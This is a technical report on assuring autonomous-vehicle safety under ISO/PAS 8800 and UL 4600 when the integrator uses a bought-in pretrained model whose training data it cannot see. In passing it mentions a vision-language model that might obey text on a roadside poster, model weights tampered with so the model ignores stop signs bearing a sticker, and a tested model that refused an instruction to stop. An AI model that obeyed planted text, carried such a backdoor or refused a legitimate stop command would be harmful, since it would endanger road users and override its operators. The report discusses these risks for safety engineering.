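These claim points are useful for a bought-in model. The integrator can write "the pretraining data contained no systematic errors that affect stop signs" as an assumption and attach whatever the provider has published in support. If the provider has published nothing, readers can at least see that the assumption is unsupported. The integrator can also base the main claim on its own test results instead of the pretraining data. That is more honest than an unsupported claim about data, but it relies more on tests, which cannot cover every input. In Hawkins's example, the evidence about data and the test results support the claim together.

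### Safety requirements

Clause 9 is the part an integrator can meet most fully. As Hawkins restates it, the integrator has to define the inputs that the AI system must handle, write a complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements, and justify them as reasonable. It also has to tell the developers of the surrounding system about any requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs.

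In the example, an analysis of the whole vehicle sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not give the number. From this number, the car's braking distance and the number of images the car needs before it can react, the developer derives three requirements for the network:

- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
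- When there is no stop sign, the probability of not reporting one must be above 99% per frame.
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The developer then translates these three requirements into one score it can measure while training the network, called mean average precision. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit the signs. It must be at least 0.90, even in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and even when a sign is damaged or partly hidden. Because one score replaces three requirements, a good result on one could hide a poor result on another. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three.

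The 95% requirement allows errors to be spread across all stop signs or concentrated on a few. A network that misses one frame in twenty of every stop sign would probably cause no harm, because the car has many chances to see each sign. A network that completely misses one sign in twenty could have the same average, but the car might then drive through the junction. The developer therefore also needs to know whether errors cluster on particular signs. This matters more for a bought-in model, because the integrator cannot check the pretraining images for missing kinds of sign.

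Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for a different network, which checks whether the car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. They start with a vehicle-level requirement to use several kinds of sensor, then work through the desired properties, the safety analysis, known weaknesses, and measures inside and outside the car. The resulting requirements include a classification accuracy of at least 99%, no more than one false classification in ten hours, and a confidence score that the module calculates at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with an alert to the driver and controlled slowing. Abbaspour and colleagues then compare the measured risk with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the thresholds if the risk is too high, for instance by raising the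 confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

In that example, if the module classifies the road each time it calculates a score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would permit 1,800 errors, far more than the limit of one error, which is what protects the driver. An integrator can use such numbers only if it knows exactly what each one counts.

An integrator can write all of these requirements without knowing anything about the pretraining, since they concern inputs and outputs. Clause 9 requires each refined requirement to trace back either to the car's safety requirements, assumptions or critical scenarios, or to the causes of a functional insufficiency. The integrator often won't know those causes, but it can trace requirements to the first group instead. It cannot write down the model's limits in advance from a description of the training data, so it has to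 find them by testing.

The detailed guidance in clause 9.5 deals with supervised learning. In a task such as detecting a stop sign, each answer is right or wrong. A vision-language-action model such as Alpamayo-R1 instead produces a driving path, and several different paths may be safe. The integrator can still set requirements for the path, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians, but can't measure performance as a simple percentage of correct answers. Setting the vehicle-level target may also be harder. The BMW paper expresses doubt that such a target is available in usable form for Level 3 cars.

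### Choice of technology and transfer learning

Clause 10 requires the company to justify that the AI technology it chose can meet the safety requirements. The company must allocate those requirements to components, define sufficient measures to meet them, and support those measures with an argument. It must also identify any safety-relevant differences between the computers used for development and the one in the car. The work products include the architecture, the development process and the finished component.

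An integrator can test a bought-in model to justify using it, add safeguards such as monitors or a second detection method, and compare the model's outputs on the development computer and the car's computer. The clause requires the company to analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs, but to analyse the architectural elements only "where reasonably practicable". If the provider of a closed model publishes little about it, an integrator could argue that analysing the model's internals is not practicable. Evidence of the development process is harder to supply, because the integrator can document only its own stage.

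The developer in Hawkins's example also starts from a pretrained model. It uses YOLO, a common design for detecting objects, and saves effort by starting from a network that an autonomous truck had already used for perception. Hawkins argues that the two vehicles' driving scenes are similar enough for the earlier weights to speed up learning without compromising the safety requirements. The developer logs its design choices and the resulting improvements. It then trains many candidate networks, keeps those that meet the requirements, and selects the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

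The argument from similarity is reasonable for a truck and a car that both drive on roads. It is weaker for a backbone trained on general photographs, and weaker still for a language model trained on web text. In those two cases, the integrator has to rely almost entirely on testing after fine-tuning. The York paper also cites 2023 research by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on apparently harmless data can change its behaviour in unintended ways. The integrator therefore has to test whether fine-tuning has removed old abilities or restrictions, as well as whether the model has learned the new skill.

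Transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, has its own heading in Annex G of the final draft. The section is at most a page long and is listed under "training safety measures", next to robust learning and data augmentation. This placement suggests that the drafters saw transfer learning mainly as a way to improve a network. For an integrator, it also means that another company's unknown data influences the network in the car.

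The same annex mentions distillation among considerations for the computer in the vehicle. Distillation could help with a bought-in model because the integrator can store, inspect and correct the examples used to train the small model, and count how many show heavy rain. It cannot do this with the provider's pretraining data. But many small models have pretrained bases of their own, including NVIDIA's in-car model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, so distillation would not remove the unknown data from a car that uses that model.

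### Alignment of intention

In the final draft, the same annex has a short section called "alignment of intention". The York paper quotes the document's definition of value alignment, which is behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". These values and intent may conflict. For example, if a driver tells a car to go faster past a school, obeying may serve the driver's intent but violate human values. An overly cautious model might refuse an instruction it should obey, and in the York group's tests one model refused to stop when told to.

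The paper lists five methods from the document and matches them with techniques from AI research. The last column below shows what an integrator could do with a model it bought.

| Method in ISO/PAS 8800 | Matching technique, according to the York paper | Possible for the integrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Testing the model for harmful abilities, or for problems in its actual use | Yes, through the model's inputs and outputs |
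| Ethical framework | Published frameworks for arguing that an AI system is ethically acceptable | Yes, for the vehicle as a whole |
| Value specification | Written instructions that tell the model how to behave | Yes, but nothing forces the model to follow them |
| Reward modelling | Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Only if the provider allows further training, and at high cost |
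| Robustness testing | Evaluation on a well-defined task | Yes |

An integrator can therefore use four of the five methods, but alignment is harder than that suggests. Written instructions are a weak control for steering because the model that must obey them also interprets them. The York paper says this method remains unproven in safety-critical uses until someone tests it in context. It also says that ISO/PAS 8800 gives alignment only a few short sections, while developers of general-purpose AI treat it as a central safety problem.

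### Data

Clause 11 is the longest normative clause, at about 16 pages, and causes an integrator the most trouble. It requires a lifecycle for "the datasets used in the development of the AI system". According to Hawkins, this must cover gathering, creating, analysing, verifying, validating, managing and maintaining the data. The company must look for shortcomings in a dataset that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, find their causes and specify countermeasures. It must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to the safety requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) builds a full process on this clause, from data collection through labelling and curation to maintenance.

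The developer Hawkins describes collected about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes and set aside a fifth of each class for internal testing. It then checked the images against five data requirements. An integrator can do the same for the data it uses in fine-tuning, but not for the data the provider used to train the model.

| Data requirement | What the developer in the example did | What an integrator can say about unknown pretraining images |
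|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | Compared two cameras and found similar performance and identical resolution | They may come from any number of cameras |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed the German signs that do not apply in the UK | It cannot find or remove foreign signs |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the people who drew the boxes and checked random samples | The images may not have boxes at all |
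| Equal numbers of each sign | Merged rare wildlife signs into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs | It cannot count the signs |
| Images for every viable combination of conditions | Found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones | It cannot count the conditions |

Even a developer with full control does not meet a strict reading of the last requirement. The example names six conditions with three or four settings each, which gives 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 kinds of sign in every combination would take about 74,000 images, more than the developer collected. Some combinations cannot occur, and synthetic images can fill some gaps, but the developer still has to argue that the remaining gaps do not matter. An integrator that doesn't know the pretraining data has a larger version of the same problem and less evidence to support its argument.

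How far an integrator can meet clause 11 largely depends on whether the pretraining data count as "used in the development of the AI system". On a literal reading they do, because they shaped the parameters in the car. In that case, an integrator that can obtain neither the data nor a detailed account of them cannot fully meet the clause. On a narrower reading, the AI system begins with the integrator's project, so only the fine-tuning data count. The integrator could then meet the clause, but the evidence would leave out most of the training.

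Hawkins's example follows the narrower reading. It requires all the images used to resemble those from the car's camera, and then checks the 52,000 new images. It reports no check of the images that trained the truck's network, although those images influenced the starting weights. Hawkins does not present the example as a ruling on the clause, but an assessor who accepted it could hardly object to an integrator that used a bought-in backbone in the same way.

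The literal reading seems safer to me, since a bad pattern learned from the provider's data can survive fine-tuning. But it would exclude almost every pretrained model whose provider keeps its data private, including models that perform better on the road than any the integrator could train.

Abbaspour and colleagues say that the clause covers supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. They do not list reinforcement learning, which is the last training stage of Alpamayo-R1. An integrator using such a model would have to work out for itself how the dataset requirements apply to the scoring method.

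### Testing and safety analysis

Clause 12 requires a company to test the components that can run alone, and then the complete AI system. According to Hawkins, each test case needs a pass or fail criterion, and the cases must cover the input space adequately. Engineers must choose them using established methods from ISO 26262, such as testing at the edges of each input range. The company must then confirm that the system still meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle.

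In the example, people who did not take part in the development assembled the test images and added extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The developer also used DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal proof, to find how much artificial haze the network could tolerate. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The integrator can pass a limit like this on to the car's designers, who might stop the system from operating in thicker fog.

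An integrator can run most of these tests on a bought-in model. Some methods need more access, though, and the battery study lists several that suit AI systems:

| Test method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Measuring accuracy statistically, with a confidence interval | The model's outputs and new labelled data |
| Adding noise or other disturbances to the input | The model's outputs |
| Searching for groups of inputs with many errors | The model's outputs |
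| Cases chosen by experts after studying the model and its data | Some documentation, or the data themselves |
| Following the model's gradients towards inputs that cause errors | The parameters |
| Explaining which parts of an input influenced the result | Usually the parameters |
| Cross-validation, which trains and tests on different divisions of the data | The training data and the means to train again |

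With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, the integrator can use every method here except cross-validation of the pretraining, though it can cross-validate its own fine-tuning. With a model on a provider's servers, the integrator can do little beyond the first three methods. In either case, the provider may have trained on images that later appear in the integrator's test set, which would make the results look too good. The safest remedy is for the integrator to test on new images collected after the provider finished training.

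Clause 12 requires tests to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", which is particularly difficult for foundation models because nobody has a complete list of what they can do. How much this matters depends on what the model can output. A sign detector attached to a bought-in backbone can output only boxes and labels, whatever else the backbone learned. The range of possible results is far larger when a vision-language model writes free text that another program turns into driving commands. The requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, so an integrator may be able to meet it by allowing only a short list of commands and testing for unwanted uses of them.

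Clause 13 requires a safety analysis that looks for errors, finds their causes and leads to measures against them. Companies can adapt familiar methods, such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. According to the battery study, engineers usually evaluate the risk of a failed test, trace the failure to the requirements, the dataset or the model's design, and change whichever was responsible.

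An integrator often cannot trace the causes of a bought-in model's errors past the provider. Suppose a sign detector misses signs covered with snow. A developer with its own training data can count the snowy images. An integrator can do this only for its fine-tuning set, but it can also add snowy images, fine-tune again and measure the errors. If they fall, a shortage of examples was probably at least part of the cause. If they do not, the cause may lie in the pretraining or the network's design, and the integrator can only work around it, for instance by adding another sensor or excluding heavy snow from the operational design domain. Clause 13 concerns the AI system's errors and does not prevent such measures, but the integrator should state that they control errors whose cause it did not find.

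### Operation and retraining

Clause 14 applies once the car is on the road. Its headings cover field data collection, measures against new risks and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. One section covers retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment together. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a company must approve a modified AI system again before returning it to operation.

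An integrator can record cases in which the car misread a sign, add them to its fine-tuning data and repeat the tests, much as a developer with its own network would. When the provider releases a new base model, however, the integrator has to fine-tune and test again before using it, and the assurance argument for the old model does not carry over automatically. If the model is open, the integrator can keep using the old version. If it runs on the provider's servers, the integrator may not know about a change unless the contract requires notice, and could then be operating a modified system that it had not approved.

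The battery study points out that training data reflect the conditions in which they were collected, so the integrator must keep checking in service that its assumptions from training still hold. A sign detector, for example, could become outdated when a country introduces a new sign. The integrator knows which signs were in its own data and can watch for new ones. It does not know the assumptions behind the provider's data, so there it can only watch for unfamiliar inputs and falling accuracy.

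### Frameworks, tools and the gaps in ISO 26262

Clause 15 covers the software that a company uses to produce its models. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* explains that the tool rules from Part 8 of ISO 26262 apply to this software, including machine-learning frameworks, labelling programs, simulators and test programs.

The developer in Hawkins's example uses generative AI as such a tool to produce the missing images of glare and heavy rain, then checks a random sample for relevance and accuracy. The example does not cover clause 15, so it gives no grade for the generator. The tool rules would probably require more evidence because the developer checks only a sample. ISO/PAS 8800 adds no specific guidelines for AI-based tools.

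A pretrained model's classification can change within a single project. A vision-language model that labels training images is a tool. If the integrator fine-tunes the same model and installs it in the car, it becomes a component, and the evidence about its labelling will not be enough. A model that trains a smaller one by distillation is also a tool, but its outputs form a dataset, so clause 11 applies to them.

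Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. In the final draft, its headings cover Part 4, on system development, and Part 6, on software, but not Part 8, which covers supplier agreements, the qualification of existing software and the proven-in-use argument. The annex therefore probably does not compare those supplier routes in detail with the needs of a learned model. Elsewhere in ISO/PAS 8800, clause 15 takes up Part 8's tool rules, and clause 6 has a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, which may refer to Part 8's other rules.

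### The planned ISO 8800 series

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. The committee had considered replacing it with new specifications in at least two parts, again of a lighter type than a full International Standard. It abandoned these proposals, the second on 16 March 2026 according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October 2026 it instead registered two projects for full International Standards, under the shorter title "AI Safety".

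ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts for the whole series, so it would be the natural place to say whether a pretrained base is a component, a starting point for training or something else. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain the general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle, independent of any particular AI technology or application. Later parts are to give examples and add detail for specific methods, such as machine learning, and the series is meant to leave room for new methods. The scope gives no numbers or dates for these later parts. Neither scope mentions foundation models.

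The registered scopes also omit the sentences in the ISO/PAS 8800 scope that exclude the development of AI outside the vehicle and specific guidelines for AI-based tools. Committees often revise a scope during drafting, so these exclusions may return. If they do not, the new series could cover a provider's work more directly than ISO/PAS 8800 does.

A separate project may help integrators sooner. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a technical report, ISO/AWI TR 25016, that the international working group on safety and AI began on 2 June 2026. The entry does not name the use cases. A worked example with a bought-in model would be especially useful, because Hawkins's example has no outside provider and the one network it borrows had already been used to drive a truck.

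## What does UL 4600 require of a safety case that rests on a bought-in model?

UL 4600 requires the integrator to argue that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, regardless of how much the integrator knows about the model's training. ISO/PAS 8800 places many of its requirements on the development of the AI system, and an integrator often has no records of the provider's part of that development. UL 4600 is more flexible about evidence, so missing training records probably do not rule out conformity. But they leave a gap in the argument, which the integrator has to close with tests, safeguards and monitoring on the road.

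### How the prompts work

Most of the 291 pages in UL 4600's third edition list prompts, graded from mandatory down to recommended. UL 4600 requires a company to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. The company also has to justify excluding a condition, such as snow. If it excludes unpaved roads without lane markings, it can rely on maps to keep the car away from them, but it also has to show that it will quickly find paved roads that are temporarily unmarked during resurfacing.

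An integrator can exclude snow or unpaved roads in this way, but not the model's pretraining, which affects every output wherever the car drives. The integrator therefore has to argue that the risk from pretraining is acceptable.

UL 4600 also covers disorderly places unless the safety case specifically excludes them. UL's examples include a car that has to park in a farm field among cows and randomly placed hay bales, with no markings and nobody directing traffic, and a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the street among hoses and falling debris. A developer might choose a vision-language model for these situations because its pretraining probably included cows, hay bales and fires. That is a reasonable argument for trying the model, but the size of the provider's dataset does not show that the car will stop for a fire hose. The integrator needs to test the model on such scenes in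 the vehicle.

UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add anything else relevant to their product. An integrator using a vision-language model might add the possibility that the model treats words on a roadside poster as an instruction. Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, explains in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that UL 4600 provides criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe what the case must look like.

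### What counts as safe

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definitions, which apply to the whole item, not only to the vehicle. An item is safe if its risk after mitigation is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", and acceptable means sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case sets. The company writing the safety case therefore decides what level of risk is acceptable. UL confirms that the standard sets neither an acceptable level of risk nor pass/fail criteria.

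UL 4600 highly recommends, in prompt 6.1.1.3.a, that companies add up the risks of the whole item. Suppose a company sets a limit of 10 serious collisions per billion kilometres. It allows 2 for pedestrians the bought-in detector misses and 7 for all other causes, a total of 9. If its tests can only show that the detector's share is below 4, the total rises to 11 and the argument fails. The company could lower the car's speed where there are many pedestrians, add a radar, or reduce the risk from other causes. The same detector could therefore be acceptable in a slow shuttle but not in a robotaxi.

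### Training data and machine learning

UL 4600 covers the validation of any function that uses machine learning. Its scope includes "the effects of potentially inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data", with machine learning training data, test data and field reports given as examples.

The word "effects" matters for a bought-in model because the integrator can measure effects in the model's behaviour without seeing the training data. If the pretraining images contained few children, for example, the integrator can photograph children in many settings and compare the miss rate with that for adults. By contrast, Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the datasets themselves, so an integrator that cannot inspect the pretraining data may not be able to meet it in full. Individual UL 4600 prompts may still call for more specific evidence about the data, including its origin. The integrator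 can then offer whatever the provider has published, and should mark it as the provider's claim.

This approach works only for effects the integrator thinks to look for. A developer can search its own data for rare groups before training, but an integrator has to guess which groups are rare, or collect a large and varied test set and look for clusters of errors.

The model's output format determines how directly the integrator can test what it detects. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) reports Koopman's example of how a safety case can address pedestrian avoidance. The car manoeuvres around detected pedestrians, and it stops if it cannot. Both steps depend on detection, so the safety case also needs evidence that the car detects pedestrians. If a separate network draws boxes around pedestrians, the integrator can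 count the ones it missed. A vision-language-action model such as Alpamayo-R1 outputs a path and some reasoning, neither of which lists every pedestrian it detected. The integrator can remove a pedestrian from a simulated scene and check whether the path changes, but this is slower and depends on the quality of the simulation.

### Tools, off-the-shelf and legacy components

UL's outline of a training course on UL 4600 groups tool qualification, off-the-shelf components and legacy components under one topic. A model that the integrator downloads and installs is an off-the-shelf component in the ordinary sense. If the integrator uses the model to label images or generate simulated scenes, it is a tool. The standard's scope covers defects in tools and engineering support systems as well as in the item, so the safety case needs an argument for both uses.

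UL 4600 gives the integrator more freedom than ISO 26262 alone. Conformity with ISO 26262 can support the safety case but is not required, and a company may use different functional safety standards for different subsystems if each is acceptable. An integrator could apply ISO 26262 to the braking controller and ISO/PAS 8800 to the pedestrian detector. For the pretrained base, where the ISO 26262 routes for existing software fit badly, it could argue from tests and a separate safeguard. It would then have to explain why this evidence is good enough, and there is no published method for deciding that in advance.

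A simulator that uses a pretrained model to generate scenes needs particular care, because the scope also covers "imprecise, inaccurate, or incomplete simulation models". The integrator can recreate recorded drives in the simulator and compare the driving model's behaviour in the real and simulated versions. Agreement on ordinary drives is good evidence that the simulator is accurate for ordinary scenes, but weaker evidence for the rare events that were the reason for using it.

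Tampering is harder to deal with under this standard. Someone could alter a model's parameters before the integrator downloads them, so that the model ignores a stop sign with a particular sticker. UL 4600 requires a security plan and has some prompts on security problems unique to autonomous vehicles, but otherwise it leaves the details of information security out of scope, so the integrator needs another standard for them.

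### Components assessed out of context

A model provider might want to have its model assessed once, as an element out of context, and sell the result to many integrators. Such an assessment is limited because UL 4600 defines "safe" in terms of the risk of a particular item in a particular environment, and the provider does not know either. The assessment could show that a detector found 99.5% of the pedestrians in a specified test, with certain cameras and in certain light. Whether missing the other 0.5% is tolerable depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and how many people cross its path.

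The provider's argument could still save the integrator work if its assumptions are precise enough to check. The integrator can compare its own car with a condition such as "images of at least 1,920 pixels across, from a camera 1.2 to 1.8 metres above the road", but not with "suitable for automotive use". This kind of assessment is most useful for a model that the integrator installs without fine-tuning.

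### Changes and the safety case

The scope includes updates, upgrades and retirement, as well as changes in the car's surroundings, such as new types of object and new behaviour by other road users. A detector that worked well in 2024 may meet a kind of electric scooter that was rare when the provider collected its images.

Radlak and colleagues observed that the first edition of UL 4600 mapped only some of its content to ISO 26262, and only partially to the change-management clauses in Part 8. Those clauses suit a change to a few lines of code. A new base model from the provider may change every output, and average performance can improve while new errors appear. The integrator should therefore run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list the pedestrians that only the old version found. If 35 of 40 such pedestrians are partly hidden behind parked vans, the new version has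 a weakness that a better average would not show. Every claim in the safety case that relied on the old results then needs new evidence.

A model that runs on the provider's servers is harder to handle. The item includes off-board functions that help control the vehicle, so when the provider changes such a model, it changes the item. If the integrator does not know about the change, its safety case no longer matches the vehicle. A contract can require the provider to give notice of changes. The car can also record the model's version with each answer and stop using the service if the version changes unexpectedly. This works only if the provider reports versions honestly and the car can drive safely without the service.

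According to Koopman's FAQ, UL can update UL 4600 whenever necessary, and a company may keep claiming conformance to an older edition for a reasonable transition period.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement the company keeps taking after deployment to check whether its safety case still holds. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, list three questions for these indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. For a pedestrian detector, the company could count near misses, late detections and images unlike any in the test set.

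Late detections are a useful example because they measure the network itself. Suppose the safety case for a fleet of robotaxis assumes that the camera network reports a pedestrian too late for normal braking in at most 2 of every 10,000 encounters. The cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. After each trip, software searches the recording to find when the camera network first reported each pedestrian that any sensor eventually tracked.

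If the fleet meets 70,000 pedestrians a week, the assumption allows for an average of 14 late detections. The weekly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √14, or 3.7. The company might set the alarm at 26, just over three standard deviations above the average. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, there will be a false alarm in about one week in 400. If the rate doubles, the average will rise to 28 and the alarm will go off in about two weeks out of three.

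This indicator would catch a general decline but could miss one concentrated in a small group. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and the network detects 5% of these pedestrians late, which is 250 times the assumed rate. The fleet meets 140 wheelchair users a week, so the average number of late detections rises by only 7, from 14 to 21, and the alarm goes off in only about one week in six. A separate count for wheelchair users would reveal the problem in the first week. An integrator that knows nothing about the pretraining data should therefore keep separate counts for many groups of people and many conditions, and either accept more false alarms or set each threshold higher.

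The indicator also misses any pedestrian whom no sensor tracked. The company needs other sources to find those cases, such as collision reports, complaints and human review of a random sample of recordings.

When an indicator raises an alarm, the company looks for the root cause. Fratrik and Nneji list training data, testing, operations and procedures among the possible causes. The company then uses the findings to improve the vehicle's design, the safety case and the risk evaluation. An integrator can add images to its own fine-tuning data, but if that does not help, it has to change something outside the network, such as the speed limit or the sensors.

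### Who checks the argument

Experts on the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case. According to Koopman's FAQ, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor's report states how far the company conforms to the standard but does not disclose the contents of the safety case.

This division of work is less suitable for a bought-in model because it relies on the development team knowing the technology well, and the people who know how the model learned work for the provider. An independent assessor can trace the claim "the detector works in rain" to a test report and confirm that the report exists. But if the claim traces only to a provider's brochure, the case could be traceable and still poorly supported. A careful integrator would bring in someone who can challenge the machine learning evidence, even though the independent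 audit might not require that expertise.

Several of the most important decisions remain matters of judgement:

| Topic in the scope of UL 4600 | Evidence for a model whose training the integrator never saw | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or biased training data | Error rates for different groups and conditions on new images | Whether the groups cover what the pretraining missed |
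| Incorrect test data | Records of how people collected and labelled the images, with a second person labelling a sample | How many labelling errors are tolerable |
| Imprecise simulation | Behaviour in recorded drives and in simulated copies | Whether agreement extends to rare events |
| Defective tools | Human checks of labels and generated scenes | How large a sample to check |
| Updates | Old and new versions compared on the same recordings | Which new errors the vehicle can tolerate |

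UL said in 2020 that conformance with UL 4600 "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle", according to The Robot Report. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and an early member of the panel that approved the standard, told Mobility Engineering Tech, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". He thought the standard makes a company assemble its safety argument in a structured way. An integrator still needs an engineering method for the model, and ISO/PAS 8800 provides part of one.

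### Koopman's later arguments

Koopman has since argued that the vocabulary of safety engineering needs revision, including the definition of a safety case in UL 4600. That definition, taken from a British defence standard, refers to a given application in a given environment. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, objects that nobody can fully describe the environment of a car on public roads. He also points out that a driverless car has nobody to enforce its operating limits, handle surprises, or interpret traffic rules sensibly.

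Developers hope that vision-language models will take over some of that work, since they can reason about unusual scenes. If an integrator relies on a model for this, the safety case depends on an ability that is hard to specify and therefore hard to test.

Koopman proposes that a safety case should show that engineers have made the system meet a comprehensive set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A vehicle would be acceptable only if it met all of them, so a low total risk would not be enough. One reason he gives in his slides is that US regulators order or negotiate recalls over patterns of crashes, as with a Tesla recall that followed an investigation of 956 crashes and 29 deaths. Another is that risk can fall unevenly on particular people. The San Francisco Fire Department recorded 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them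 in the Tenderloin, a poor district.

The wheelchair example shows why this matters for a bought-in model. A fleet could meet its overall target for missed pedestrians and still put wheelchair users at far greater risk. Prompt 6.1.1.3.a, on summing risks, would not by itself reveal this. A constraint on the miss rate for each group would, but only if someone had identified wheelchair users as a group.

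Koopman's proposed definition also makes a smaller change, requiring a "sound" argument where UL 4600 requires a "valid" case. In logic, an argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Engineers may not always use the words so strictly, but the distinction is useful here. An integrator that has never seen the pretraining data can make the argument "the pretraining data were adequate, so the detector is adequate" valid by adding premises, but cannot show that it is sound.

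His other main argument is that "testing alone does not create safe software", and he complains that arguing for safety through brute-force testing is "a pervasive narrative". *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reported in June that he had taken up the subject again at a conference, this time for AI that acts through a physical machine. His argument holds for rare accidents, because showing with 95% confidence that a detector causes fewer than 2 serious collisions per billion kilometres would require driving about 1.5 billion kilometres without one. A fleet of 200 cars driving 300 kilometres each per day would need 68 years.

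This is a problem for integrators because testing is the main evidence they can collect themselves. But Koopman defines safety engineering as hazard analysis, risk assessment, risk mitigation, validation and feedback from the field, and an integrator can do all of these for a bought-in model. His argument therefore doesn't rule out such models, only a safety case that consists of benchmark scores, including the simulated driving scores NVIDIA publishes for Alpamayo.

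Some of Koopman's opponents would accept a positive risk balance, where the vehicle causes less harm overall than human drivers. A company could argue that a fleet that saves many lives should not have to wait until it meets every constraint, because people die in ordinary cars in the meantime. The US National Academies' findings on the limits of mathematical proof also give some support to relying on testing. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) answers part of this by comparing the car industry's usual criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk, to calling food non-toxic. Food also has to be edible, and similarly, a car that regulators would not recall may still not be acceptably safe.

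Koopman's view seems stronger for bought-in models than for other software, because the models' errors may be concentrated in situations that nobody has examined. A favourable average gives little information about those situations. The word "comprehensive" weakens his proposal, because nobody can be sure that a list of constraints is complete. UL 4600 has the same problem with its prompts.

### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 compared

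An integrator building a fully autonomous car has good reason to use UL 4600 for the vehicle's safety case and ISO/PAS 8800 for the argument about the learned component. UL 4600 allows this, and companies already combine it with other standards. For example, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) pairs it with ISO 5083, which covers the design and validation of automated driving systems. For a Level 2 car with a bought-in model, ISO/PAS 8800 is more useful because UL 4600 does not cover how well the driver supervises.

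| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems in series-production road vehicles, at any level of automation | The whole autonomous product, including off-board functions that help control it |
| Data | Requirements for the datasets used in development | An argument that risk is acceptable despite possible flaws in training, test and field data |
| Suppliers | General clauses apply to bought-in models; its contents list has no clause for them | Off-the-shelf and legacy components are a topic of their own; other standards can supply the evidence |
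| Updates | New approval of a modified AI system before it returns to the road | Updates are in scope, and field data feed back into the safety case |
| Independent checking | A clause on evaluating the assurance argument; ISO does not certify | Self-assessment, then an independent assessor who may work for the same company |

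## What would a model's supplier have to hand over, and what do suppliers provide today?

The requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 apply to the company that builds the product, so a model provider that makes no vehicle parts can ignore both. But that company cannot fully meet several of the requirements without information that only the model provider has. Providers publish some of this information today. NVIDIA, which wants car makers to use its driving models, publishes a fair amount but keeps its training data private. Meta prohibits the use of its Llama models to operate vehicles.

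### What an integrator needs

The table separates what the two documents ask of the integrator from what only follows for the provider.

| Evidence | What the documents ask of the integrator | What follows for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11: requirements for the datasets used in development. UL 4600: an argument about flawed training data | Records of what the pretraining data contain and where they came from |
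| Intended use and limits | Clause 9: a definition of the inputs the system must handle | A statement of the cameras, image sizes and tasks the provider had in mind |
| Test results | Clause 12: component tests with pass or fail criteria | The provider's own results, with the conditions of each test |
| Known failure modes | Clause 13: a search for errors and their causes | A list of the errors the provider has already found |
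| Versions and changes | Clause 14: new approval of a modified system. UL 4600: updates are in scope | A fixed version number and notice before a change |
| Incident reports | Both: data from the road after deployment | Reports of failures that other customers have found |
| Access for assessment | Both: somebody has to evaluate the safety argument | Permission for an assessor to see training and test records |

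Only the data row comes close to directly requiring the provider's own records, and only if pretraining data count as data "used in the development" of the system. For the other rows, the integrator can produce some evidence by testing the model. The agreement that ISO 26262 requires between customer and supplier could cover all seven items, but a company that downloads a model signs no comparable agreement.

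Evidence is more useful when it is detailed. Suppose a provider reports that its network finds 99.5% of pedestrians. If the test included 1,000 pedestrians, the network missed 5, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If the test included 100,000, the network missed 500, and the range narrows to between 0.46% and 0.55%. The integrator also needs to know the camera, lighting, distances and network version used in the test.

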